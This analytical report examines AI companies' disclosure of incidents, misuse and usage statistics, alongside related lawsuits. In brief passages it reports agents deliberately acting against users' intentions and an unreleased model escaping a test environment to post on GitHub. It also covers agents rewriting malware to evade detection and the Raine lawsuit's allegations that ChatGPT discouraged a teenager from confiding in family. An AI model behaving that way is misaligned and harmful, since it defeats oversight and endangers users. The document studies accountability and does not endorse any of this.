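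The Associated Press (2026) reported both sides' accounts of the dismissals in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*. OpenAI cited a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that the three broke its policies on handling sensitive information. It insisted that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The researchers disputed this and accused the company of putting its interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was the manner of communicating with METR, and replied that talking to METR was the job. In a letter, the three said they feared that OpenAI's communication about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

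Outsiders cannot settle this without seeing the messages and the policies. A company may legitimately dismiss someone who mishandles confidential material, even if the recipient is a safety organisation. But if employees cannot tell which conversations with an approved evaluator are allowed, the cautious ones will probably say less. Written permission to share confidential information, like the permission Anthropic has given its staff for METR's investigation, would reduce the uncertainty.

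### Reports on misuse

AI companies also publish accounts of people who misuse their models. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. They fall into seven areas, from cyberattacks and fraud to surveillance and biological misuse. Earlier reports in the series appeared in March, August and November 2025, so the gaps between reports have been five, three and ten months.

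Individual cases can be very detailed. In one, Anthropic describes a Russian-speaking operator who targeted more than 20 organisations, many of them in Ukraine. The operator's AI agents checked whether security products had detected the group's malware, then rewrote the malware until the products no longer detected it. The report names the malware, which helps defenders search for it. Outsiders can check parts of this case, because in July Microsoft had described how the group attacked hotel Wi-Fi. Anthropic generally describes victims by type, such as an airline or an energy company.

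Readers cannot tell from these cases how common misuse is, how many accounts Anthropic investigated or how many abusers it failed to notice. Anthropic states that the cases "aren't typical misuse" but the most notable and novel examples it has identified. The company disrupted every operation in the report, but that follows from how it chose the cases.

The same problem affects the report's reassuring claim that none of the cases involved Claude Fable or the Mythos models, Anthropic's most capable, apart from one case of illicit distillation (using a model's output to train a rival). This might be because the safeguards on those models work, because fewer people use them, or because their abusers are harder to catch. An outsider would need the number of users of each model and an independent estimate of how much misuse Anthropic's software misses to tell these explanations apart.

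### What companies tell investors

Publicly traded companies in the United States must legally tell investors about material risks, meaning those a reasonable investor would consider important. Allmendinger and colleagues tested whether this requirement leads companies to disclose AI harms. They collected 9,001 incidents from three public databases and 18,229 filings by 328 companies. Language models sorted both into 24 types of risk, such as discrimination or security weaknesses. On samples of 100, the main model's labels scored about 0.9 for agreement with a human's, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement.

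For 1,901 incidents, the researchers had one company filing from before the incident and one from after. In half of these cases, neither filing mentioned the type of risk involved. Companies added the risk after the incident in only 99 cases.

Mentioning a type of risk also discloses much less than reporting an incident. Companies reported in their filings only 33 of the 1,901 incidents, or 1.7%. Meta, for example, added AI agents to its list of risks without acknowledging that the risk had already materialised. However, the share of incidents for which filings did not mention the risk at all fell from 68% in 2022 to 26% in the first half of 2026.

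Some matches could be luck, since a company that lists many risks will sometimes name the right one. To check, the researchers shuffled the types of risk among each company's incidents. By chance alone, companies would have given an earlier warning of 29% of harms to society at large, such as disinformation, but they actually did so for 1%. Chance therefore doesn't explain why companies omit these harms. Such harms seldom cost the company money, so it has little legal reason to mention them.

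The study covers only companies that file with the SEC. This is an important gap for the events of 2026, because it excludes OpenAI and Anthropic, which are private. OpenAI was linked to more incidents than any company in the study except Alphabet. A general sentence about AI errors could count as a warning of a particular failure, so the filings covered at most half of these incidents. The researchers also could not observe what an incident cost a company.

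### What voluntary disclosure achieved

The disclosures of July 2026 helped other organisations discover that they were involved in incidents. OpenAI was able to connect the attack described in Hugging Face's notice with its own agents. OpenAI's statement then led Anthropic to search its records, and Anthropic told organisations about break-ins they had not noticed. The companies' reports contained far more information than the short statement that California's form would have required. Before the breach, according to The Decoder, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI had given METR access to internal models and non-public information. METR's report in May, which resulted from this access, documented 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions.

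Companies sometimes disclose incidents without obvious pressure. KQED noted that OpenAI, the day before its statement on Hugging Face, had disclosed that another unreleased model had escaped a test environment and posted to GitHub, a site for sharing code. But the developer told the public first, without a journalist asking, in only two of the six cases in the table, both Anthropic's. Hugging Face, the outside researchers and the press could find the other four partly because the agents had left traces outside the developer's network.

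A voluntary system also yields the least information about companies that do not look for incidents. Anthropic staff found the company's fourth incident only because they were assembling records for METR, and a company that had not arranged an outside review might have found nothing to disclose.

OpenAI has asked California for stricter rules. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, quoted Darren Kimura, the chief executive of an AI software company, who thought the proposal might protect OpenAI from smaller rivals that could not afford the extra monitoring, but accepted that the protections might be necessary. His objection has some force against expensive monitoring requirements, but much less against a duty to report incidents that a company already knows about.

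On this evidence, voluntary disclosure can produce excellent reports, but the public cannot count on receiving one. A legal duty would be most useful for requiring a first notice by a deadline, since OpenAI withheld that notice in the wiki case and Google delayed its own. Detailed analysis would still depend heavily on companies' cooperation, unless officials or independent investigators could demand the logs.

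### How to find out what is missing

The European Commission could resolve one dispute by publishing the date on which OpenAI reported the wiki incident. If OpenAI did so before Reuters contacted the company, it had at least told a regulator while keeping the matter from the public. If it reported the incident afterwards, press attention would appear to have prompted the report.

Researchers could estimate the number of undisclosed incidents by comparing two separate lists, as biologists compare two catches to estimate the number of fish in a lake. Suppose OpenAI's internal list contained 30 outside websites that its agents had used, and 15 of these were among the 18 that Yoon counted. Yoon's search would have found half of OpenAI's list. If it also found about half of all the sites, the total would be around 36. The two lists together contain 33 sites, so about three would remain undiscovered.

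The estimate assumes the two searches were independent, but both would tend to find the busiest sites, so the true total would probably be higher. OpenAI would also have to give its list to a third party, although it would not need to publish the names of the sites. If the company had already disclosed most of the estimated total, voluntary disclosure would look fairly reliable, at least for incidents that leave traces on the public web.

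Incidents that stay inside a company's network would require a different test. An independent team could run a search like Anthropic's on every frontier developer's records, using the same months and the same definition of an incident, then compare the results with what each company had published. The team would also need to record when each company first learned of an incident, because only that date would show whether the company had failed to notice it or had chosen to delay disclosing it.

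## What published usage statistics show and leave out

AI companies publish usage statistics far more regularly than accounts of incidents. When OpenAI (2026) introduced Signals, its programme of figures on ChatGPT, it promised quarterly updates and named accountability as one of the needs the figures would serve. To serve that need, the figures would have to show when a product harms people, and outsiders would need some way to check them.

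### OpenAI's figures on ChatGPT

*How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025), by a team from OpenAI, Duke and Harvard, analysed one message from each of about 1.1 million conversations, drawn at random from consumer accounts between May 2024 and June 2025. Software removed personal details, then a language model classified the messages without any researcher reading the conversations. The model sorted each message into one of 24 categories, such as translation or how-to advice, and judged whether it was for work. It also saw up to ten earlier messages, because a request for "10 more" makes no sense alone.

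Practical guidance, information seeking and writing made up about 77% of ChatGPT use. Programming accounted for 4.2% of messages, and relationships and personal reflection for 1.9%, a share the team considered "fairly small". But people were sending about 2.6 billion messages a day in June 2025, so 1.9% would be some 50 million.

Percentages alone can also hide growth. Between June 2024 and June 2025, the share of messages related to work fell from 47% to 27%, while the number of such messages more than tripled, from 213 million to 716 million a day. Readers can see this only because the study gave total message counts.

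OpenAI released version 3.0 of Signals on October 26, 2026. Its 24 spreadsheets classify a million messages a month up to September 2026. Rijo (2026) went through all of them in *Writing drops from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since July 2024*, and also found that image and other media requests had risen from 2.0% to 8.8%, while help with programming, maths and data analysis had fallen from 13.5% to 4.6%.

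The charts in OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026) give shares of messages and rankings of countries but no message counts, so a headline about writing "dropping" is hard to interpret. Chatterji and colleagues found that total messages grew more than fivefold between July 2024 and July 2025, so the number of writing requests must have more than tripled that year even though their share shrank. Similarly, if the share of conversations containing dangerous advice halved while use grew fivefold, there would be two and a half times as many such conversations.

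### Anthropic's Economic Index

The first edition of Anthropic's Economic Index, in early 2025, kept only conversations that might involve an occupational task. Chatterji and colleagues thought this filter partly explained why programming made up 33% of the work-related Claude conversations but only 4.2% of ChatGPT messages. They also thought the two products attracted different users.

As of the June 2026 edition, Anthropic (2026) samples conversations every day, where earlier editions each relied on a single week, and sorts them into work, personal use and coursework. Personal use makes up around 35% of conversations on weekdays and just under 50% at weekends, when people use Claude less for slide decks and marketing copy and more for emotional support, medical questions and investment advice. Anthropic also classifies Claude's outputs, of which explanations were the most common (17% of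 conversations), followed by documents and reports (15%) and guidance (11%). Anthropic's public dashboard shows usage by US state or occupation.

Some of these figures are relevant to policy. When people write a blog post in Claude's chat products, the median conversation has 13 rounds of back-and-forth, while the median Claude Code session that produces a blog post contains a single human prompt. A legislator who wants to know how closely people supervise AI systems could use that comparison without exposing anyone.

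The classification shows much less about whether Claude's answers are good. Explanations of photosynthesis and of how much of a medicine is safe to take would presumably both count as explanations, whether or not they were correct. Readers learn that medical questions increase at weekends, but not how often Claude answers them incorrectly.

Microsoft has published comparable work on its Copilot chatbot. Its researchers analysed 200,000 conversations from 2024 to see which occupations' tasks people asked it to help with. A company report in December 2025 drew on 37.5 million conversations from consumer accounts and found that health was the most common topic on phones. These reports, too, mainly describe what people wanted.

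### Exclusions for scope and exclusions for privacy

Every company report leaves some people out. Some exclusions protect users, while others follow from the subject of the study, and a company could reverse those without exposing anyone. The table lists the main exclusions in OpenAI's data.

| Left out | Apparent reason | What outsiders cannot see |
|---|---|---|
| Users who opted out of training | Users' choice | How the most privacy-conscious people use ChatGPT |
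| Users with a declared age under 18 | Protection of minors | Harm to children and teenagers |
| Deleted conversations (2025 study) | Users' choice | Exchanges that people may have regretted |
| Banned accounts (2025 study) | Not given | Much of the most serious misuse |
| Business accounts and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent | Scope | Failures in workplaces and by agents |
| Occupational groups under 100 users (2025 study) | Privacy | Patterns in small professions |

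The exclusion of banned accounts matters most for accountability. OpenAI bans people for breaking its rules, so a sample without them will understate rule-breaking. The company could publish separate totals for banned accounts with little risk to anyone's privacy.

Excluding minors is easier to defend, but it means the figures don't cover the group that many parents and legislators worry about most. The exclusion also relies on the age people declare, so a 15-year-old who claims to be 20 is counted as an adult.

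The categories leave out more than any of these exclusions do. None of the 24 in the 2025 study identifies harassment, self-harm or a wrong answer. A request to write a threatening message to a former partner would probably count as "personal writing or communication", as would a request for a birthday greeting. The categories also describe only the user's request, not ChatGPT's reply. Another classifier in the study judged whether the user seemed satisfied with the exchange, but a user may be very satisfied with medical advice that is confident and mistaken.

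OpenAI could add categories such as threatening messages under the same privacy protections it already applies to categories such as recipes, including minimum group sizes and differential privacy.

### The AI Observatory

In August 2026, researchers from Stanford, MIT and other institutions launched the AI Observatory to study usage without relying on companies' reports. Guo reports in *We still don't know how people are really using AI* (MIT Technology Review) that they combined seven existing datasets of conversations that users had consented to share. The combined set contains 24,521 conversations and 85,633 turns (a prompt and its reply), from 5,000 people using 52 models between 2023 and 2025. Anka Reuel of Stanford, who co-led the project, told Guo that "there is no independent source to corroborate" the companies' own figures.

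According to secondary accounts of the project, applying Anthropic's method to these conversations removed 48% of them, and the removed conversations contained more sexual content and harassment than the rest. The most likely cause is the filter for occupational tasks, since harassment is rarely part of a job.

If the figure is right, the effect could be large. For example, if harassment appeared in 1% of the conversations that the filter keeps and 3% of those it removes, the true rate would be about 2%, twice the rate in the filtered data. The filter would cause that difference, not privacy protection. Anthropic presented its first Index as a study of the economy, and a study of work has good reason to exclude role-play and quarrels. But readers would be wrong to treat the results as a picture of everything people do with Claude. This criticism applies less to the June 2026 edition, which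 includes personal use, although that category covers both recipes and harassment.

Like every collection that depends on consent, the Observatory's data has biases. According to a Ready Thoughts blog post, *Bell Captains and Uber Drivers Already Know What a New AI Study* (2026), one of its sources is WildChat. Gupta and colleagues found that heavy users dominate WildChat's fiction, much of it erotic. If the Observatory drew heavily on such users, its figure for sexual content would be too high for chatbot users in general.

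The choice of dataset can double the measured rate of offensive content. *SHARECHAT* (Yan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) contains 142,808 conversations that people published through the share links of five chatbots. OpenAI's moderation software flagged 2.9% of the users' messages, compared with 6.05% in WildChat. Yan and colleagues argued that people behave differently when they know in advance that researchers will read their chats, and that using conversations published after they are finished avoids this problem. But people also choose which conversations to publish, and few would choose an embarrassing one.

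Zu (2026), in *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence*, found a similar problem with politics, a less sensitive subject. Politics appeared in 3.9% of 4.3 million conversations from three public collections, but the share varied several-fold between platforms. Zu therefore treated the differences as facts about the collections and did not estimate how often AI users in general discuss politics.

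The Observatory is likewise better evidence about the filtering method than about the public. Running the same filter over one set of conversations shows what kind of material it removes, even if the set is unusual, but doesn't show that it would remove 48% of Claude's conversations. The Observatory is also too small to measure rare harms. A problem that occurs once in 10,000 conversations would appear two or three times in its data.

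### What outsiders can check

Outsiders can test OpenAI's classifier more easily than its sample. *OpenAI Signals v3.0* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) lets anyone download, reuse and adapt its data if they credit the source. According to Rijo, the accompanying notes print the classifier's instructions in full. The 2025 study also came with 100,000 WildChat messages labelled by OpenAI's model, so outsiders can judge whether the labels fit. Nobody outside OpenAI can check the labels on the private messages behind the published figures.

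OpenAI's usage figures differ between releases. The 2025 study put writing at 36% of messages in July 2024, while Signals 3.0 puts it at 34.1% for the same month. Southern (2026) noted in *ChatGPT Data* that Signals also shows less growth in information seeking than OpenAI's earlier data. The share for work is higher in Signals, at 51.6% in July 2024, whereas the 2025 study put it at 47% and falling a month earlier.

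Given the sample sizes, these gaps are probably too large to be chance. OpenAI used the same written instructions both times, but the two samples differ. The 2025 study left out people who said they were under 18, while Signals includes only accounts with a declared age of at least 18, which may exclude people who never gave an age. More users may also have opted out or deleted their accounts by the time OpenAI drew the newer sample. A different language model might produce different results from the same instructions. Outsiders cannot test these explanations without access to the messages.

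None of this suggests that OpenAI has manipulated anything. A two-point difference hardly matters in a study of writing, but it would matter a great deal in a study of a harm that affects 0.1% of users.

Other sources suggest that usage figures can depend heavily on which service is studied and how use is measured. *How People Use ChatGPT* put games and role-play at 0.4% of messages. *State of AI* (2026) found role-play unusually popular on OpenRouter, a service that connects users and developers to hundreds of models. Both could be accurate, since people who want long role-play sessions may prefer models other than ChatGPT's, and a study that measures the amount of text gives those sessions more weight than one that counts messages.

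Researchers outside OpenAI have recently become able to check how people use ChatGPT. Rutgers University's *State of the Prompt* analysed 3.4 million ChatGPT conversations from 73,852 people in the United States, who shared their conversations for a year. Only totals are public. Health was the largest topic, at one conversation in ten, and its share peaked around 5 and 6 a.m. Anthropic found that people ask Claude for sleep advice most often at about 5 a.m., which at least suggests that the daily patterns companies report are real. But the Rutgers participants were volunteers, and the study's 28 topics do not match OpenAI's categories.

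Disclosure scores do not fill this gap, because a company could have earned a good score for usage data in the 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index by publishing a figure that no one had verified.

### OpenAI's estimates of users in crisis

The best example of an aggregate figure that serves accountability came from outside these regular reports. In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's active users in a given week had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. It put possible signs of psychosis or mania at 0.07%, and signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT at 0.15%. Based on the 800 million weekly users OpenAI claimed that month, 0.15% is about 1.2 million people and 0.07% is about 560,000.

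Until then, the public had mainly heard about individual tragedies. The estimates showed that the problem was large even if it was rare, without revealing anything about any user. Health officials could compare the numbers with the capacity of crisis lines, and legislators could ask what ChatGPT said to those 1.2 million people. OpenAI partly answered that question by reporting that its updated model behaved as intended in 91% of a set of test conversations about self-harm and suicide, up from 77% for the previous version. The test conversations were harder than typical ones, so multiplying the remaining 9% by 1.2 million would not give a reliable count of bad replies.

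Outsiders could not check the estimates. If OpenAI's software wrongly flagged one user in every 1,000, false alarms would account for about 0.10 of the 0.15 percentage points, and the true number would be closer to 400,000 people than to 1.2 million. Missed cases would raise the number, and some people hint at suicide without saying anything explicit. OpenAI warned that such conversations are hard to measure because they are so rare. The clinicians who graded the model's answers agreed with one another on what makes a good reply only 71% to 77% of the time.

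Steven Adler complained that there were no earlier figures to compare these with. Collecting and publishing the same statistics again could have addressed this. Signals began four months later, but none of its seven topics covers people in crisis.

### The Raine lawsuit

Adam Raine died by suicide in April 2025, aged 16. His parents sued OpenAI that August, alleging that ChatGPT had contributed to his death, and their complaint quoted from months of conversations. According to the Center for Humane Technology, which advised the family's lawyers, the filings describe a teenager who started using ChatGPT for homework in late 2024 and gradually came to confide in it. They allege that ChatGPT mentioned suicide six times as often as he did, discouraged him from talking to family members, and kept the conversation going as the warning signs accumulated.

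The complaint also alleges that OpenAI's software flagged 377 of Raine's messages for self-harm, and that the rate rose from two or three a week in December 2024 to more than 20 a week by April. OpenAI denied responsibility in a November 2025 court filing. It argued that the complaint quoted the chats selectively, that ChatGPT had directed Raine to seek help more than 100 times, and that Raine had got around its safeguards and broken its terms of use. It gave the court fuller transcripts under seal.

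Both accounts could be true. A chatbot could recommend a crisis line 100 times and still encourage somebody to confide only in it. A reader would need the whole record in chronological order to decide which pattern dominated, but the public has only the parts each side chose to quote.

No published total would have revealed what the family alleges. Users were sending billions of messages a day, so 377 flagged messages over several months would not have noticeably changed any percentage. A weekly count of users in crisis might have included Raine, but it would not have shown the trend in his messages.

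A count of users whose flagged messages increased for three months in a row might have helped, and OpenAI could publish it without describing anyone. Anthropic has shown that a company can connect one person's sessions and still report only group results. For its June 2026 Index, it linked survey answers from about 9,700 people to as many as 20 of each person's sessions. That study covered only a few weeks and concerned people's jobs, but a similar method could track signs of distress for longer.

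Someone would first have to know that a steady increase was worth counting. The lawsuit showed this by making one person's conversations public, which meant a serious loss of privacy for the family. Once researchers know the pattern, they can use statistics to show how common it is.

### Twenty million conversations in a copyright case

Another lawsuit has set disclosure against the privacy of users who are not involved in it. *The New York Times* and other publishers accuse OpenAI of infringing their copyright, and wanted ChatGPT's conversation logs to see how often it reproduced their articles. In November 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to hand over 20 million conversations after removing identifying details. OpenAI had offered to search the sample and produce only the relevant conversations. It argued that more than 99.99% of the sample had nothing to do with the case.

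The publishers needed the whole sample to work out how often ChatGPT copied articles, because that calculation must include the conversations in which it did not. If they had received only the conversations OpenAI's searches found, they would also have had to trust those searches to find every case of copying, including cases where ChatGPT had changed a few words. Researchers are reluctant to rely on a company's own classifier for the same reasons.

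OpenAI's privacy objection was also serious. The people in the sample had no say in the matter, and the experiments on Anthropic's published interviews showed that removing names does not reliably make a conversation anonymous. An earlier order in the case had required OpenAI to keep chats that users had deleted, which must have surprised users who thought deletion was final.

District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order in January 2026. The court relied on three protections: the sample was a small part of the tens of billions of logs OpenAI held, OpenAI would remove identifying details, and a protective order would restrict who could see what remained. Lawyers and their experts can therefore examine the conversations, but the public cannot.

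A sample of that size would be very useful for studying safety, because a harm that occurs once in 200,000 conversations should appear about 100 times in it. But the publishers obtained the logs to prove copying, and protective orders normally forbid using such material for anything else. An expert who found a run of dangerous medical advice might be unable to tell anyone outside the case. Courts can force companies to open their records, but people search those records for evidence relevant to the lawsuit.

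### What would settle the question

The Rutgers panel could be the first real test of OpenAI's percentages. Its conversations run from July 2025 to June 2026, a period Signals also covers. Researchers could apply OpenAI's published instructions to the panel's conversations, adjust for the panel's mix of ages, and compare the results with OpenAI's data for the United States. Close agreement would make it much harder to argue that companies shape their figures to suit themselves. A large gap would be harder to interpret, because the volunteers might be unusual. OpenAI could narrow down the explanations by running the same comparison on the panel members' accounts, with their permission.

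To check the crisis estimates, independent clinicians would need to read some conversations in a secure environment. They could take a random sample of 1,000 users whom OpenAI's software had flagged and count how many were really at risk. They would also need a sample of users it had not flagged. If the software missed as many at-risk people as it correctly found, and most of its flags were right, a sample of 10,000 unflagged users should contain about 15 people it missed. The clinicians could publish the two error rates without quoting any conversations.

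Neither test would establish that the statistics can reveal a failure in time for anyone to act on it. Researchers could test this by looking for failures that later became public in usage data from the same weeks. Claude's degraded answers in August and September 2025 would be a good case, because Anthropic has published the dates and the faults. The company now samples conversations continuously and can study them by the hour, so for future failures it could check whether complaints, repeated requests or abandoned sessions increased when the fault began. If they did, publishing those figures regularly could alert outsiders to later failures. Otherwise, customers would still have to depend on the company to tell them.
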